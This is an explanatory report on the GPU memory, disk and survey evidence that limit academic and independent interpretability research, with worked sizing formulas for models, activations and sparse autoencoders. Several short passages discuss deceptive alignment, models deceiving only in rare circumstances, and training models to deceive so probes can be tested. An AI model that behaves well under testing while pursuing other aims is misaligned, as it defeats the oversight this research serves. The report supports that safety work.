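# Compute and storage barriers facing academic and independent interpretability researchers

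## What interpretability research needs from a model and a machine

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an AI model by examining the computation inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the practice back at least to the 1980s, long before anyone connected it with safety. Many researchers now do it hoping to find dangerous behaviour that testing from the outside misses.

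An interpretability researcher needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), a machine with enough memory to run the model, and often a lot of disk space for the data an experiment records. A company that builds a large model has all of these for its own model. An outside researcher, meaning someone at a university or non-profit or working alone, may lack any of them.

### One experiment, step by step

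A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are the numbers that flow through the layers, and they change with every prompt. The layers revise them using other numbers called weights, or parameters. Training fixes the parameters' values, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) suggests thinking of the parameters as an algorithm that the network has learned, and of the activations as the data that the algorithm transforms step by step.

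Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a model's network the country affects its completion of "The capital of France is". A simple experiment runs as follows.

1. Run the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and save the activation at layer 20, at the token "Italy".
2. Run "The capital of France is" untouched, and note the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the French prompt again, but at layer 20 overwrite the activation at "France" with the saved one from "Italy". Let the remaining layers carry on from there.
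4. Compare the probabilities with those from the untouched run.

A convenient measure is d = ln P(Paris) − ln P(Rome). Suppose, for illustration, that d is 6 on the French prompt, −5 on the Italian one and −4 after the swap. The swap moved the answer (6 + 4) / (6 + 5), or about 91%, of the way from France to Italy, so the activation at that place carries most of what the later layers use to pick the city. If the same swap at layer 30 moves d by only a few per cent, the layers after it are getting the country from somewhere else. To draw a full map, the researcher repeats the swap at every layer and every token, and over many pairs of prompts, so even a simple question can take thousands of runs.

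Changing an activation during a run is called an intervention. Activation patching is an intervention that replaces the activation with a value from another run. Researchers use it because it tests cause and effect.

A probe requires less from the model and the machine. It is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a statement is deceptive, from recorded activations. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the late 2010s used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information about grammatical categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the researcher has to intervene on the model to show that the model uses it.

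Probes also require the researcher to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this requirement. Single neurons can respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret, so an SAE rewrites each activation as a few active "features" out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In a common form, the SAE turns an activation h into feature strengths f, rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them, and learns by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. An SAE is itself a neural network, and training it requires activations from a very large body of text.

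Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one activation or weight changed slightly. Computing them requires working backwards through the network with access to its weights and intermediate activations.

### Why a chat service is not enough

An ordinary chat service accepts a prompt and returns text, and some services also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A researcher with such a service could carry out only the second step of the experiment above, the untouched run, because the service does not let users save or overwrite activations and does not return gradients. The researcher can only vary the prompt and observe the answers.

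A researcher who uses a model only through a chat window cannot inspect its internals, even if anyone may download its weights. This restriction comes from the service rather than the model.

Most safety testing consists of observing a model's answers, which is still very useful. Barez and colleagues argue that this approach fails in the hardest cases, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. If such a model behaves just as a well-aligned one would, observing more of its behaviour won't reveal the difference. They leave open whether current methods for examining a model's internals are good enough to detect the deception. Internal access provides a kind of evidence that chat access cannot, although how much that evidence is worth is disputed.

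### GPU memory and disk

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs thousands of multiplications at once. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications, so nearly everyone runs them on GPUs. The chip works at full speed only on numbers held in its own memory, which is fast, expensive and small compared with a disk. A model uses its weights for every token it produces, so to run at full speed it needs them to stay in that memory, along with the current activations. GPU memory is therefore the first limit a researcher meets. If the weights do not fit, the researcher can spread them over several GPUs or load them in pieces from slower memory, which takes longer.

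Disk is cheap, spacious but slow storage that keeps files when nothing is running. It holds the downloaded weights and any activations the researcher wants to keep for training a probe or an SAE. An experiment can't start without enough GPU memory, while disk space limits how much of its data the researcher can keep.

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter but makes the model somewhat less accurate. It also creates a problem for interpretability researchers, because the rounded model they study is not exactly the one other people use.

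A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which DeepLearning.AI published before the weights came out. This saves computation but not normally memory, because the next token may need any of the other 880 experts. The article's estimate of 50 billion parameters per token looks too low, because it equals 16/896 of the total and so ignores the parts of the network that every token passes through. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) gives a figure of about 104 billion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor built on K3, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

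### Three barriers that people run together

People who say that outsiders "cannot study" the most advanced models may be referring to any of three obstacles, and removing one often leaves the others in place.

Some developers keep their models' weights secret. Outsiders can use OpenAI's leading GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, for example, only through the developer's service. A hardware grant does not remove this barrier, because only the developer can publish the weights or give selected people access to them.

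A model's weights may also be public but too large for the researcher's machine. Models with public weights are called open-weight models. Many people call them open source, but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that, for AI models, the phrase mostly means that the weights are open. Moonshot, for example, had not disclosed Kimi K3's training data when it introduced the model. 问舟 notes that being able to download K3.1 Pro does not mean being able to run it, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, far more than any consumer graphics card can hold. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise says that Alibaba's largest open model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, requires data-centre-scale computing. NVIDIA sells that equipment, but the size of the weights alone supports the claim.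 A researcher in this position needs a bigger machine, a quantised copy, or hosted access, which means running experiments on a model that someone else keeps loaded.

Even once a model is running, the recorded activations may outgrow the disk, or the software may not do what the experiment requires. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and many interpretability tools read or edit that total. Kimi K3 instead lets each layer draw selectively on groups of earlier layers, so researchers must rethink any tool that assumes a plain sum before they can interpret its results on K3. The download page for its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries the tag "custom code", and under its sample instructions users let the loading software run code that comes with the model. The page also shows how to start a server on one's own machine, but that server, too, takes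 in messages and sends back text, so someone has to write the code that exposes the activations. A laboratory with plenty of GPUs may have nobody with the time to do it.

As open models improve, hardware becomes a bigger barrier relative to secrecy. The leading open-weight models reach scores similar to those of the best closed models two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the autumn report from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If that is right, outside researchers who want to examine a highly capable model have several to download, and the obstacle is hardware. This does not help those who want to examine the particular model a company offers its customers.

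### How large current models are

For most purposes, models can be grouped into three sizes: small (under 10 billion parameters), medium (10 to 100 billion) and large (over 100 billion). These counts include parameters that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle for a given token, since they still take up memory. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). It therefore needs the compute of a medium model but the memory of a large one.

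At the bottom of the range, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes Cisco's Antares 1B, a cybersecurity model with about 1 billion parameters, and a related model with 0.3 billion. The medium band includes Arcee's Trinity Mini, with 26 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026 and, according to 凤凰网, gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. The large band includes Upstage's Solar Open 2, with 250 billion; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with about 550 billion; and Mistral Large 4, with 1 trillion. *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) covered the preview of Mistral Large 4 in October.

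Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is at the top. Moonshot released the full system on 27 July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), and nobody appears to have released a larger open-weight model since. K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in early November according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), is the same size, and People's Daily was still calling it the largest open model in the world on 27 November. NVIDIA's planned Nemotron 4 would have more than a trillion parameters but still be smaller than K3, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model*. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 1 December that the first Nemotron 4 model is due in early 2027. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose parameter counts, so outsiders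 can't confidently place those models in the bands.

The large band, above 100 billion parameters, spans a factor of 28 in size. A machine that can handle a model of 120 billion parameters is far from adequate for K3. The band therefore includes some models that a well-equipped university group might run and others that almost no university group could.

The models people download most are far smaller than the largest new releases. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Yet in every month from January to July 2026, the largest open release from a Chinese laboratory had at least 754 billion parameters. The download figures are weak evidence of which models researchers use, because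 they are cumulative, which favours older and smaller models, and because they include downloads by commercial users and automated systems as well as scientists.

### What the evidence has to settle

Do these barriers decide which models outside researchers study, and does that distort what is known about safety?

Researchers have reasons besides limited hardware to choose small models, so a count showing that most papers use them would not establish that compute and storage barriers are the cause. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators recognised only in retrospect. Anyone hoping to take a network apart completely might well choose one like it, even with ample GPUs available. To attribute the choice of small models to the barriers, one needs to know what machines researchers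 have and whether they turn to larger models once they can.

Restricting researchers to small models distorts their findings only if larger models differ in relevant ways. If deception, for example, looks much the same inside a model of 7 billion parameters as inside one of a trillion, studying the smaller model simply saves compute. Barez and colleagues fear that as models grow, they may develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace, and that deceptive behaviour may go undetected. They present this as a risk, not a measurement. But if some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, researchers limited to small ones cannot study it, however good their methods.

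## How much memory and disk the experiments take

Researchers can mostly tell whether a machine can handle a model by multiplying a few numbers. The memory needed starts at the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes. Storing activations takes disk space equal to the number of tokens times the size of an activation times the number of places recorded. Gradients, long prompts and sparse autoencoders add to these totals, sometimes by more than the size of the model itself.

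### Memory for the weights

The memory for the weights is

M = P × b,

where P is the number of parameters and b the bytes per parameter. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, the same figures that Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) reaches.

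The table repeats the calculation for four model sizes. The first three are those of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, and the last is Kimi K3's. Many high-end gaming cards have 24 GB of memory, and common data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 have 80 GB. The newer H200 has 141 GB, according to the NVIDIA data sheet cited in RDP's *How Much VRAM Does a 70B 405B LLM Need for Inference*. A server with eight H200s therefore has 1,128 GB.

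| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Fits one 24 GB card? | Fits one 80 GB card? | Fits eight H200s (1,128 GB)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Yes, at both | Yes, at both | Yes, at both |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | No | At 4 bits only | Yes, at both |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | No | No | Yes, at both |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | No | No | No |

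A running model needs some memory beyond what its weights take up. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20% for this, which raises the 405-billion-parameter model from 810 to 972 GB at 16 bits. That still fits on the server, and the allowance doesn't change any entry in the table. It matters more for people buying cards one at a time. Two 80 GB cards hold the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 GB to spare, but the allowance is 28 GB, so a third card is safer.

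Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights exceed the server's memory by 272 GB. Ten H200s would hold the weights alone, and twelve would also cover the allowance. In practice, either setup means linking two servers and finding someone to do the engineering. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take forty H200s.

The drawback of the 4-bit column is that, for most models, the researcher studies a rounded copy. K3 is an exception because, according to NVIDIA's page for the model, Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward and so intended people to run the 4-bit version. The realistic figure for K3 is therefore 1,400 GB. Expanding the weights to 16 bits takes four times as much space and recovers no detail.

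K3's mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the GPU memory needed either. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters per token, which would take 52 GB at 4 bits and fit on a single 80 GB card. But the active experts change from token to token, so a researcher with one card would have to keep fetching them from slower memory, and an experiment that needs thousands of runs would be very slow.

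### What long prompts, gradients and SAEs add

A model generating text stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache's size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 counts keys and values separately. For Llama 3.1 70B, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A prompt of 128,000 tokens then takes about 40 GB, which is more than the model's weights take at 4 bits.

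The cache takes up an even larger share of memory in small models. According to Novita AI's *How Much RAM Memory Does Llama 3.1 70B Use?*, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 15.6 GB of cache at 128,000 tokens, almost as much as its weights at 16 bits. A 24 GB card has 8 GB left once those weights are loaded, enough for about 60,000 tokens if nothing else needs space. Prompts run together need as much cache as one prompt of the same total length, so thirty-two prompts of 4,000 tokens fill as much as one of 128,000. The cache hardly matters for the short sentences used in classic interpretability experiments, but it does matter for anyone studying agents or long chains of reasoning.

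Computing gradients takes extra memory because the software must keep intermediate values that it would otherwise discard. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's output for one token takes 8 KiB at 16 bits. Across 32 layers, the outputs for a 1,000-token prompt take about 260 MB, and the values inside each layer take many times more. Storing these values is the main extra memory requirement for a researcher who wants gradients with respect to activations, which can estimate the effects of many interventions without running each one.

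Gradients with respect to the weights take more memory because there is one for every weight, which adds another 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some researchers also need to train the model, for example to make it behave deceptively and then test whether a probe can detect the deception. Training usually also requires storing running averages for each weight. Novita AI estimates that full training takes 60 GB, 500 GB and 3.25 TB for the three Llama sizes, or about four times the memory of the 16-bit weights. LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, reduces this to 16, 160 and 950 GB. These are a vendor's rough estimates, and the 16 GB figure looks too low because the frozen weights alone take that much at 16 bits.

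A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also needs memory for its own weights. If it reads activations of width n (the number of values in each activation) and has m features, its encoder and decoder have n × m weights each, or about 2nm in all. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion parameters and a width of 3,584. An SAE for it with 131,072 features has about 940 million weights, which take 3.8 GB at 4 bytes each. One with about a million features has 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as Gemma itself. Training with a gradient and two running averages per weight takes four times the memory of the weights alone, or about 15 GB for the smaller SAE and 120 GB for the larger.

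That is for one SAE at one place in the model. Researchers who trace a computation from layer to layer need a dictionary of features at every layer. Many use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its input. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, used transcoders to look for features that let a model comply with harmful requests when they are inactive. Their largest model, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers, and each layer's transcoder has 163,840 features. The encoders alone took roughly 46 GB, almost three times the 16 GB of the model. The model fits on a 24 GB gaming card but the encoders do not, so on 24 GB cards they had to load the encoder weights piece by piece as the computation needed them. On NVIDIA's larger B200 they could load everything at once, with each copy of the model and encoders taking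 about 62 GB.

### Disk for recorded activations

The disk space for activations is

D = T × n × b × s,

where T is the number of tokens, n the width of an activation, b the bytes per number and s the number of recording sites. A site is one place in one layer.

Storing activations takes far more disk space than storing the text that produced them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) reports that a token of text takes 2 bytes on disk, while its activation at one site in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 KB, 4,096 times as much. A gigabyte of tokenised text therefore produces about four terabytes of activations at that site.

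A well-documented large case is Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its own open models and gave away. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained most of the SAEs on 8 billion tokens each and stored activations at 4 bytes per number. For one site of Gemma 2 9B the formula gives

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 TB,

or 104 TiB. (A tebibyte, TiB, is about 1.1 terabytes, and a pebibyte, PiB, about 1.13 petabytes.) The paper's figure is about 100 TiB.

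The paper's experiments recorded three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the block that follows them, and the running total at the end of the layer. The 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers, which makes 126 sites. The smaller Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which makes 78 sites, and a width of 2,304. Applying the formula to all 204 sites gives just under 18 PiB, which is close enough to the paper's figure of about 17 PiB for planning a disk purchase.

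The project's total was about 20 PiB because the team trained some SAEs on 16 billion tokens, covered a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model and kept extra tokens in reserve. It produced more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 counting the versions trained at different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues put the computing at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's release announcement (2024) put it at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. A university group would struggle to get that much computing.

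The disk also has to be fast, because an SAE is a shallow network that trains quickly and so needs a rapid supply of data. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one training step for an SAE with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds and used 4,096 activations. That is 59 MB per step, or about 1.3 GB per second, which is consistent with the paper's statement that training one SAE on the 9B model without delays requires reading more than 1 GiB per second. An ordinary hard drive reads a couple of hundred megabytes per second. Google's team spread the reading over several servers and had many training jobs share each server, so that one pass over the disk could supply data to SAEs with different settings.

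Lieberum and colleagues stored activations instead of regenerating them each time because they expected to use the same data many times. They wanted to retrain SAEs at will and to vary sparsity separately from other settings. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

The paper gives no prices, but we can estimate the computation it avoided. Running a model over text takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so running a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is around 11 days on one A100 GPU working at half its peak speed. Repeating the run for each of hundreds of SAEs would take years of GPU time. A small group training a single SAE might well accept the 11-day wait, particularly if the alternative is finding 115 TB of fast disk.

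Lieberum and colleagues say that generating activations on the fly is better when disk space has a hard limit, when fast reading is unavailable, or when the researcher knows the right settings in advance. The first two conditions fit many university clusters better than they fit Google. The cost comparison is probably right for a company that can buy more disk at the going price, but it is of little use to a student with a fixed quota.

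Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first release took about a fifth as much storage. The largest of these Gemma 3 models would still fit on a single 80 GB card at 16 bits per parameter.

### Two projects of more ordinary size

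Most researchers never attempt anything like Gemma Scope, but disk space can still affect an ordinary project. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied whether models trained to reason follow a different internal path on hard problems or only a longer one in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They ran eleven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, usually five times each, and recorded activations as the models wrote their solutions.

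Their archive takes about 3 TB, although they kept only five layers and every tenth token. For a 10,000-token solution from QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers of width 5,120, a complete record of the layer outputs would take 6.6 GB at 16 bits per value. The sampled record takes 51 MB, or 1/128 as much. For the shallowest model in the study, the fraction is 1/56. If most of the archive consists of activations, as the paper indicates, keeping every layer and token would have taken between about 170 and 380 TB.

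Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that sampling at a fixed interval of ten tokens may miss finer changes along the path. Even with sampling, the runs took several weeks to months, using three 80 GB H100s for the larger models and NVIDIA's smaller L40S cards for the rest. The main bottleneck was saving the activations during generation, which slowed the models substantially. A group with enough memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model comfortably may therefore still find it hard to record its activations.

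Swain and Dutta had a different version of the problem with transcoder features. Qwen3-8B's transcoders have 36 × 163,840, or about 5.9 million, features, each with a value at every token. Stored in full at 2 bytes per value, these take nearly 12 MB per token and 2 to 8 GB per prompt. Only a few features are active at a time, so almost all of the values are zero. Storing just the non-zero values and their positions cut a prompt to roughly 25 MB. For the study's approximately 86,000 prompts, the full tables would have filled at least 170 TB, and the sparse versions about 2 TB.

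This saving loses no information, unlike Gjølbye and colleagues' sampling, but it works only for features. Raw activations have few zeros, so a researcher without an SAE or a transcoder cannot use it.

### Ways to economise, and what they cost

The easiest way to save space is to store activations at 16 bits instead of 32, which halves every figure above for Gemma Scope. He et al. did this for their own SAEs, citing Gemma Scope's finding that the two precisions perform about equally well.

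A more drastic approach is to store nothing. He and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. The language model fills a buffer with activations, the SAE trains on random draws from it, and when half the buffer is gone the model refills it. In this way one A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. They estimate that saving the activations first would have taken about 2 TB and a reading speed of at least 500 MB per second. (At 8 KB per activation, 2 TB holds only about 240 million tokens, so they have a much smaller store in mind than Google's.)

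If the activations aren't saved, training a second SAE at the same position with a different number of features means generating them again. A group that wants to try ten settings has to generate the same activations ten times, unless it can train the SAEs at the same time.

The online method also needs more GPU memory as the language model grows, because the model stays loaded throughout training, alongside the SAE and its gradients. Researchers who save activations first can unload the model before training begins. When Fudan's team trained on several GPUs, each one held a full copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which takes a manageable 16 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits doesn't fit on an 80 GB card, so the same arrangement is impossible. The online method therefore makes SAEs practical to train on small models but helps much less with large ones.

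Researchers can keep the stored activations but compress them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that rounds each activation value to 8 bits and then applies an ordinary file-compression algorithm, which together cut storage by a factor of up to 3.6. For a run on Llama 3.2 1B with 300 million tokens, the paper reports that storage fell from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That is a roughly fivefold reduction, which doesn't quite match the 3.6 figure, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

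Rounding introduces a sizable reconstruction error of 12.5%. The library's trained tools still captured about 70 to 80% of the variation in what they were trained to reproduce, similar to earlier implementations, so the loss seems tolerable at this scale. It would be more worrying for a researcher looking for a faint signal. Stronger compression also takes longer to write, though a team that writes once and reads many times soon makes up that time. In Draye and colleagues' speed tests, using stored activations was faster than regenerating them once training reused each one several times.

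The largest saving comes from reusing activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many different activations an SAE needs for a fixed amount of training. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 1.28 billion activation presentations, either using a new activation each time or cycling through a buffer as small as 1/128 of the total. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the SAE can reconstruct.

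Quality rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. An SAE with about 16,000 features came within 0.005 of the best score using 20 million activations, replayed 64 times. This cut storage from 9.54 TiB to 152.6 GiB, which fits on a laptop. Larger SAEs needed more distinct activations. With 128,000 features, the buffer had to hold 160 million activations, which took 1.19 TiB, an eighth of the original storage. At the largest training budget, doubling the number of features roughly doubled the buffer required. Quality also levelled off in other layers, in three Qwen3 models, on mathematical text and Python code, and with other types of SAE.

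A buffer may miss rare features. Koriagin and colleagues note that if activations were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be absent from a buffer of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and replaying the buffer could not recover it. For example, a buffer of 20 million tokens would miss a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens about 14% of the time, and would otherwise contain only a handful of examples. The full 1.28 billion tokens would contain about 128. Explained variance would barely differ between the two, because such a feature contributes almost nothing to the average. But safety researchers may be looking for such features, since a model that deceives only in special circumstances may seldom do so in ordinary web text.

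Koriagin and colleagues also checked how easily another AI model could describe the features, and the scores stayed high with the smaller buffers. But they did not directly test for rare features, and they did only one training run for each setting in the main experiment. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters and did not measure how long the whole process takes. The saving looks real for general-purpose SAEs on small models, but I would be more hesitant to rely on it when searching for rare behaviour.

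If the result carries over to Google's setting, one site of Gemma 2 9B would need a buffer of 160 million activations, which takes 1.1 TB at 16 bits, a hundredth of what Gemma Scope used. However, this extrapolates to six times the largest training budget in the experiments.

Researchers can also reduce the resources they need after training, when they work out what each feature means. They usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate each feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reads the meaning from the weights of the model and its transcoders, with only a brief run to check candidate words. It needs no dataset, and its descriptions match or beat those of existing methods for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. Features that depend on context still require the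 text and the recorded activations, and these features are the most likely to matter for something like deception.

Finally, a researcher can download SAEs that someone else has paid to train. Google and Fudan released theirs to make this possible. Downloading them costs almost nothing, but it limits the work to models with released SAEs.

### Which methods stay cheap as models grow

The next table uses the two formulas to compare methods on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, with everything stored at 16 bits. It leaves out the 140 GB for the model itself and the extra memory that training needs. The steering entry is for adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. The cross-layer transcoder, in the last row, is a transcoder whose features at one layer can also contribute to the output of every later layer.

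| Method | Size of the trained tool | Activations to store |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with one vector | 16 KB | Almost none |
| Probe at one layer, 10,000 examples | 16 KB | 164 MB |
| Probes at all 80 layers, 10,000 examples | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
| One SAE, 131,072 features, 8 billion tokens | 4.3 GB | 131 TB |
| The same SAE, replaying 160 million activations | 4.3 GB | 2.6 TB |
| SAEs at three sites in every layer, 8 billion tokens | 1 TB | 31 PB |
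| Cross-layer transcoder, 65,536 features per layer, 300 million tokens | 3.6 TB | About 400 TB |

Probes and steering need almost no resources beyond those used to run the model, whatever its size. A probe needs one activation from each of a few thousand examples, and a wider model makes each activation only a few times larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes full SAE collections as resource-intensive compared with steering and probing, as does the original *Gemma Scope* paper (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

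Activation patching also needs little disk, but it can take many runs. Patching each layer at each token of a 10-token prompt in this model takes 800 runs per pair of prompts, which is manageable. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes 800,000 runs, each a thousand times longer. Researchers who study long outputs have to choose a few places to patch or fall back on gradients.

Cross-layer transcoders are at the other extreme because they need a separate set of decoder weights for every pair of layers, so their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which works out to about 20 billion weights for a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. With the same number of features per layer, a version for the 70-billion-parameter model would have about 1.8 trillion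 weights, which at 16 bits each would not fit in the memory of the eight-H200 server.

Google faced the same obstacle. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make computation grow roughly linearly instead of quadratically, and split the weights over many chips. They still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they offered a reduced tool that covers four layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also warns that tracing circuits with such tools can take a great deal of compute on bigger models, and suggests dictionaries of 16,000 features instead of 262,000.

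Researchers who cannot afford to run these methods may not be missing the best ones. In the same announcement, the Google team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though it still expects them to be useful to others. One 80 GB card is enough to probe and steer a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a cheap external drive can hold the files. A probe for Kimi K3 would be just as small, but running the model would take two servers.

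## Surveys of the hardware that outside researchers have

There is little evidence on what machines outside researchers have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still described academic access to GPUs with figures from a 2024 survey.

### The 2024 baseline

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) examines which models academics have the resources to train from scratch, starting with a survey of their hardware. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and was shared by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions around the world replied, about 60% of them PhD students.

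The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one experiment. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090 (a gaming card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). Only 10% could use H100s, then the newest generation. 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total, enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits or a 405-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Four RTX 3090s can run a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. So the typical academic of 2024 could run a medium model, at least for a few days. But Kimi K3's 4-bit weights alone would fill eighteen A100s, more than the 8 to 16 GPUs at the upper end of the survey, and 41% of respondents said their cluster could not run one job across several servers.

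Of the respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction at 3 or less out of 5, where 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to". Several complained of queues. One reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said queues grew much longer before deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues is weak evidence about academia as a whole because it covers only 50 volunteers. Even with a random sample of that size, the 66% figure would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. It is also hard to tell which way the sample is biased. People frustrated with their cluster may be more likely to respond, but people in the Slack channels the survey reached may belong to better-equipped groups.

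The survey also came out of a study of training, which needs far more hardware than most interpretability work. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, would take about a month on eight H100s. The finished model needs 14 GB for its weights and can run on one gaming card. One respondent complained that it was hard to fit anything above 7 billion parameters without links between servers. That makes sense for training, but not for running a model on a data-centre GPU. About 57% of respondents used GPUs for "model analysis", the answer closest to interpretability, but the paper does not report their hardware separately. None of the nineteen questions concerned disk space.

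### What has changed since

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so newer evidence comes from counts of machines and from published papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted mentions of GPUs from 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the chip's peak speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the combined peak speed of four A100s.

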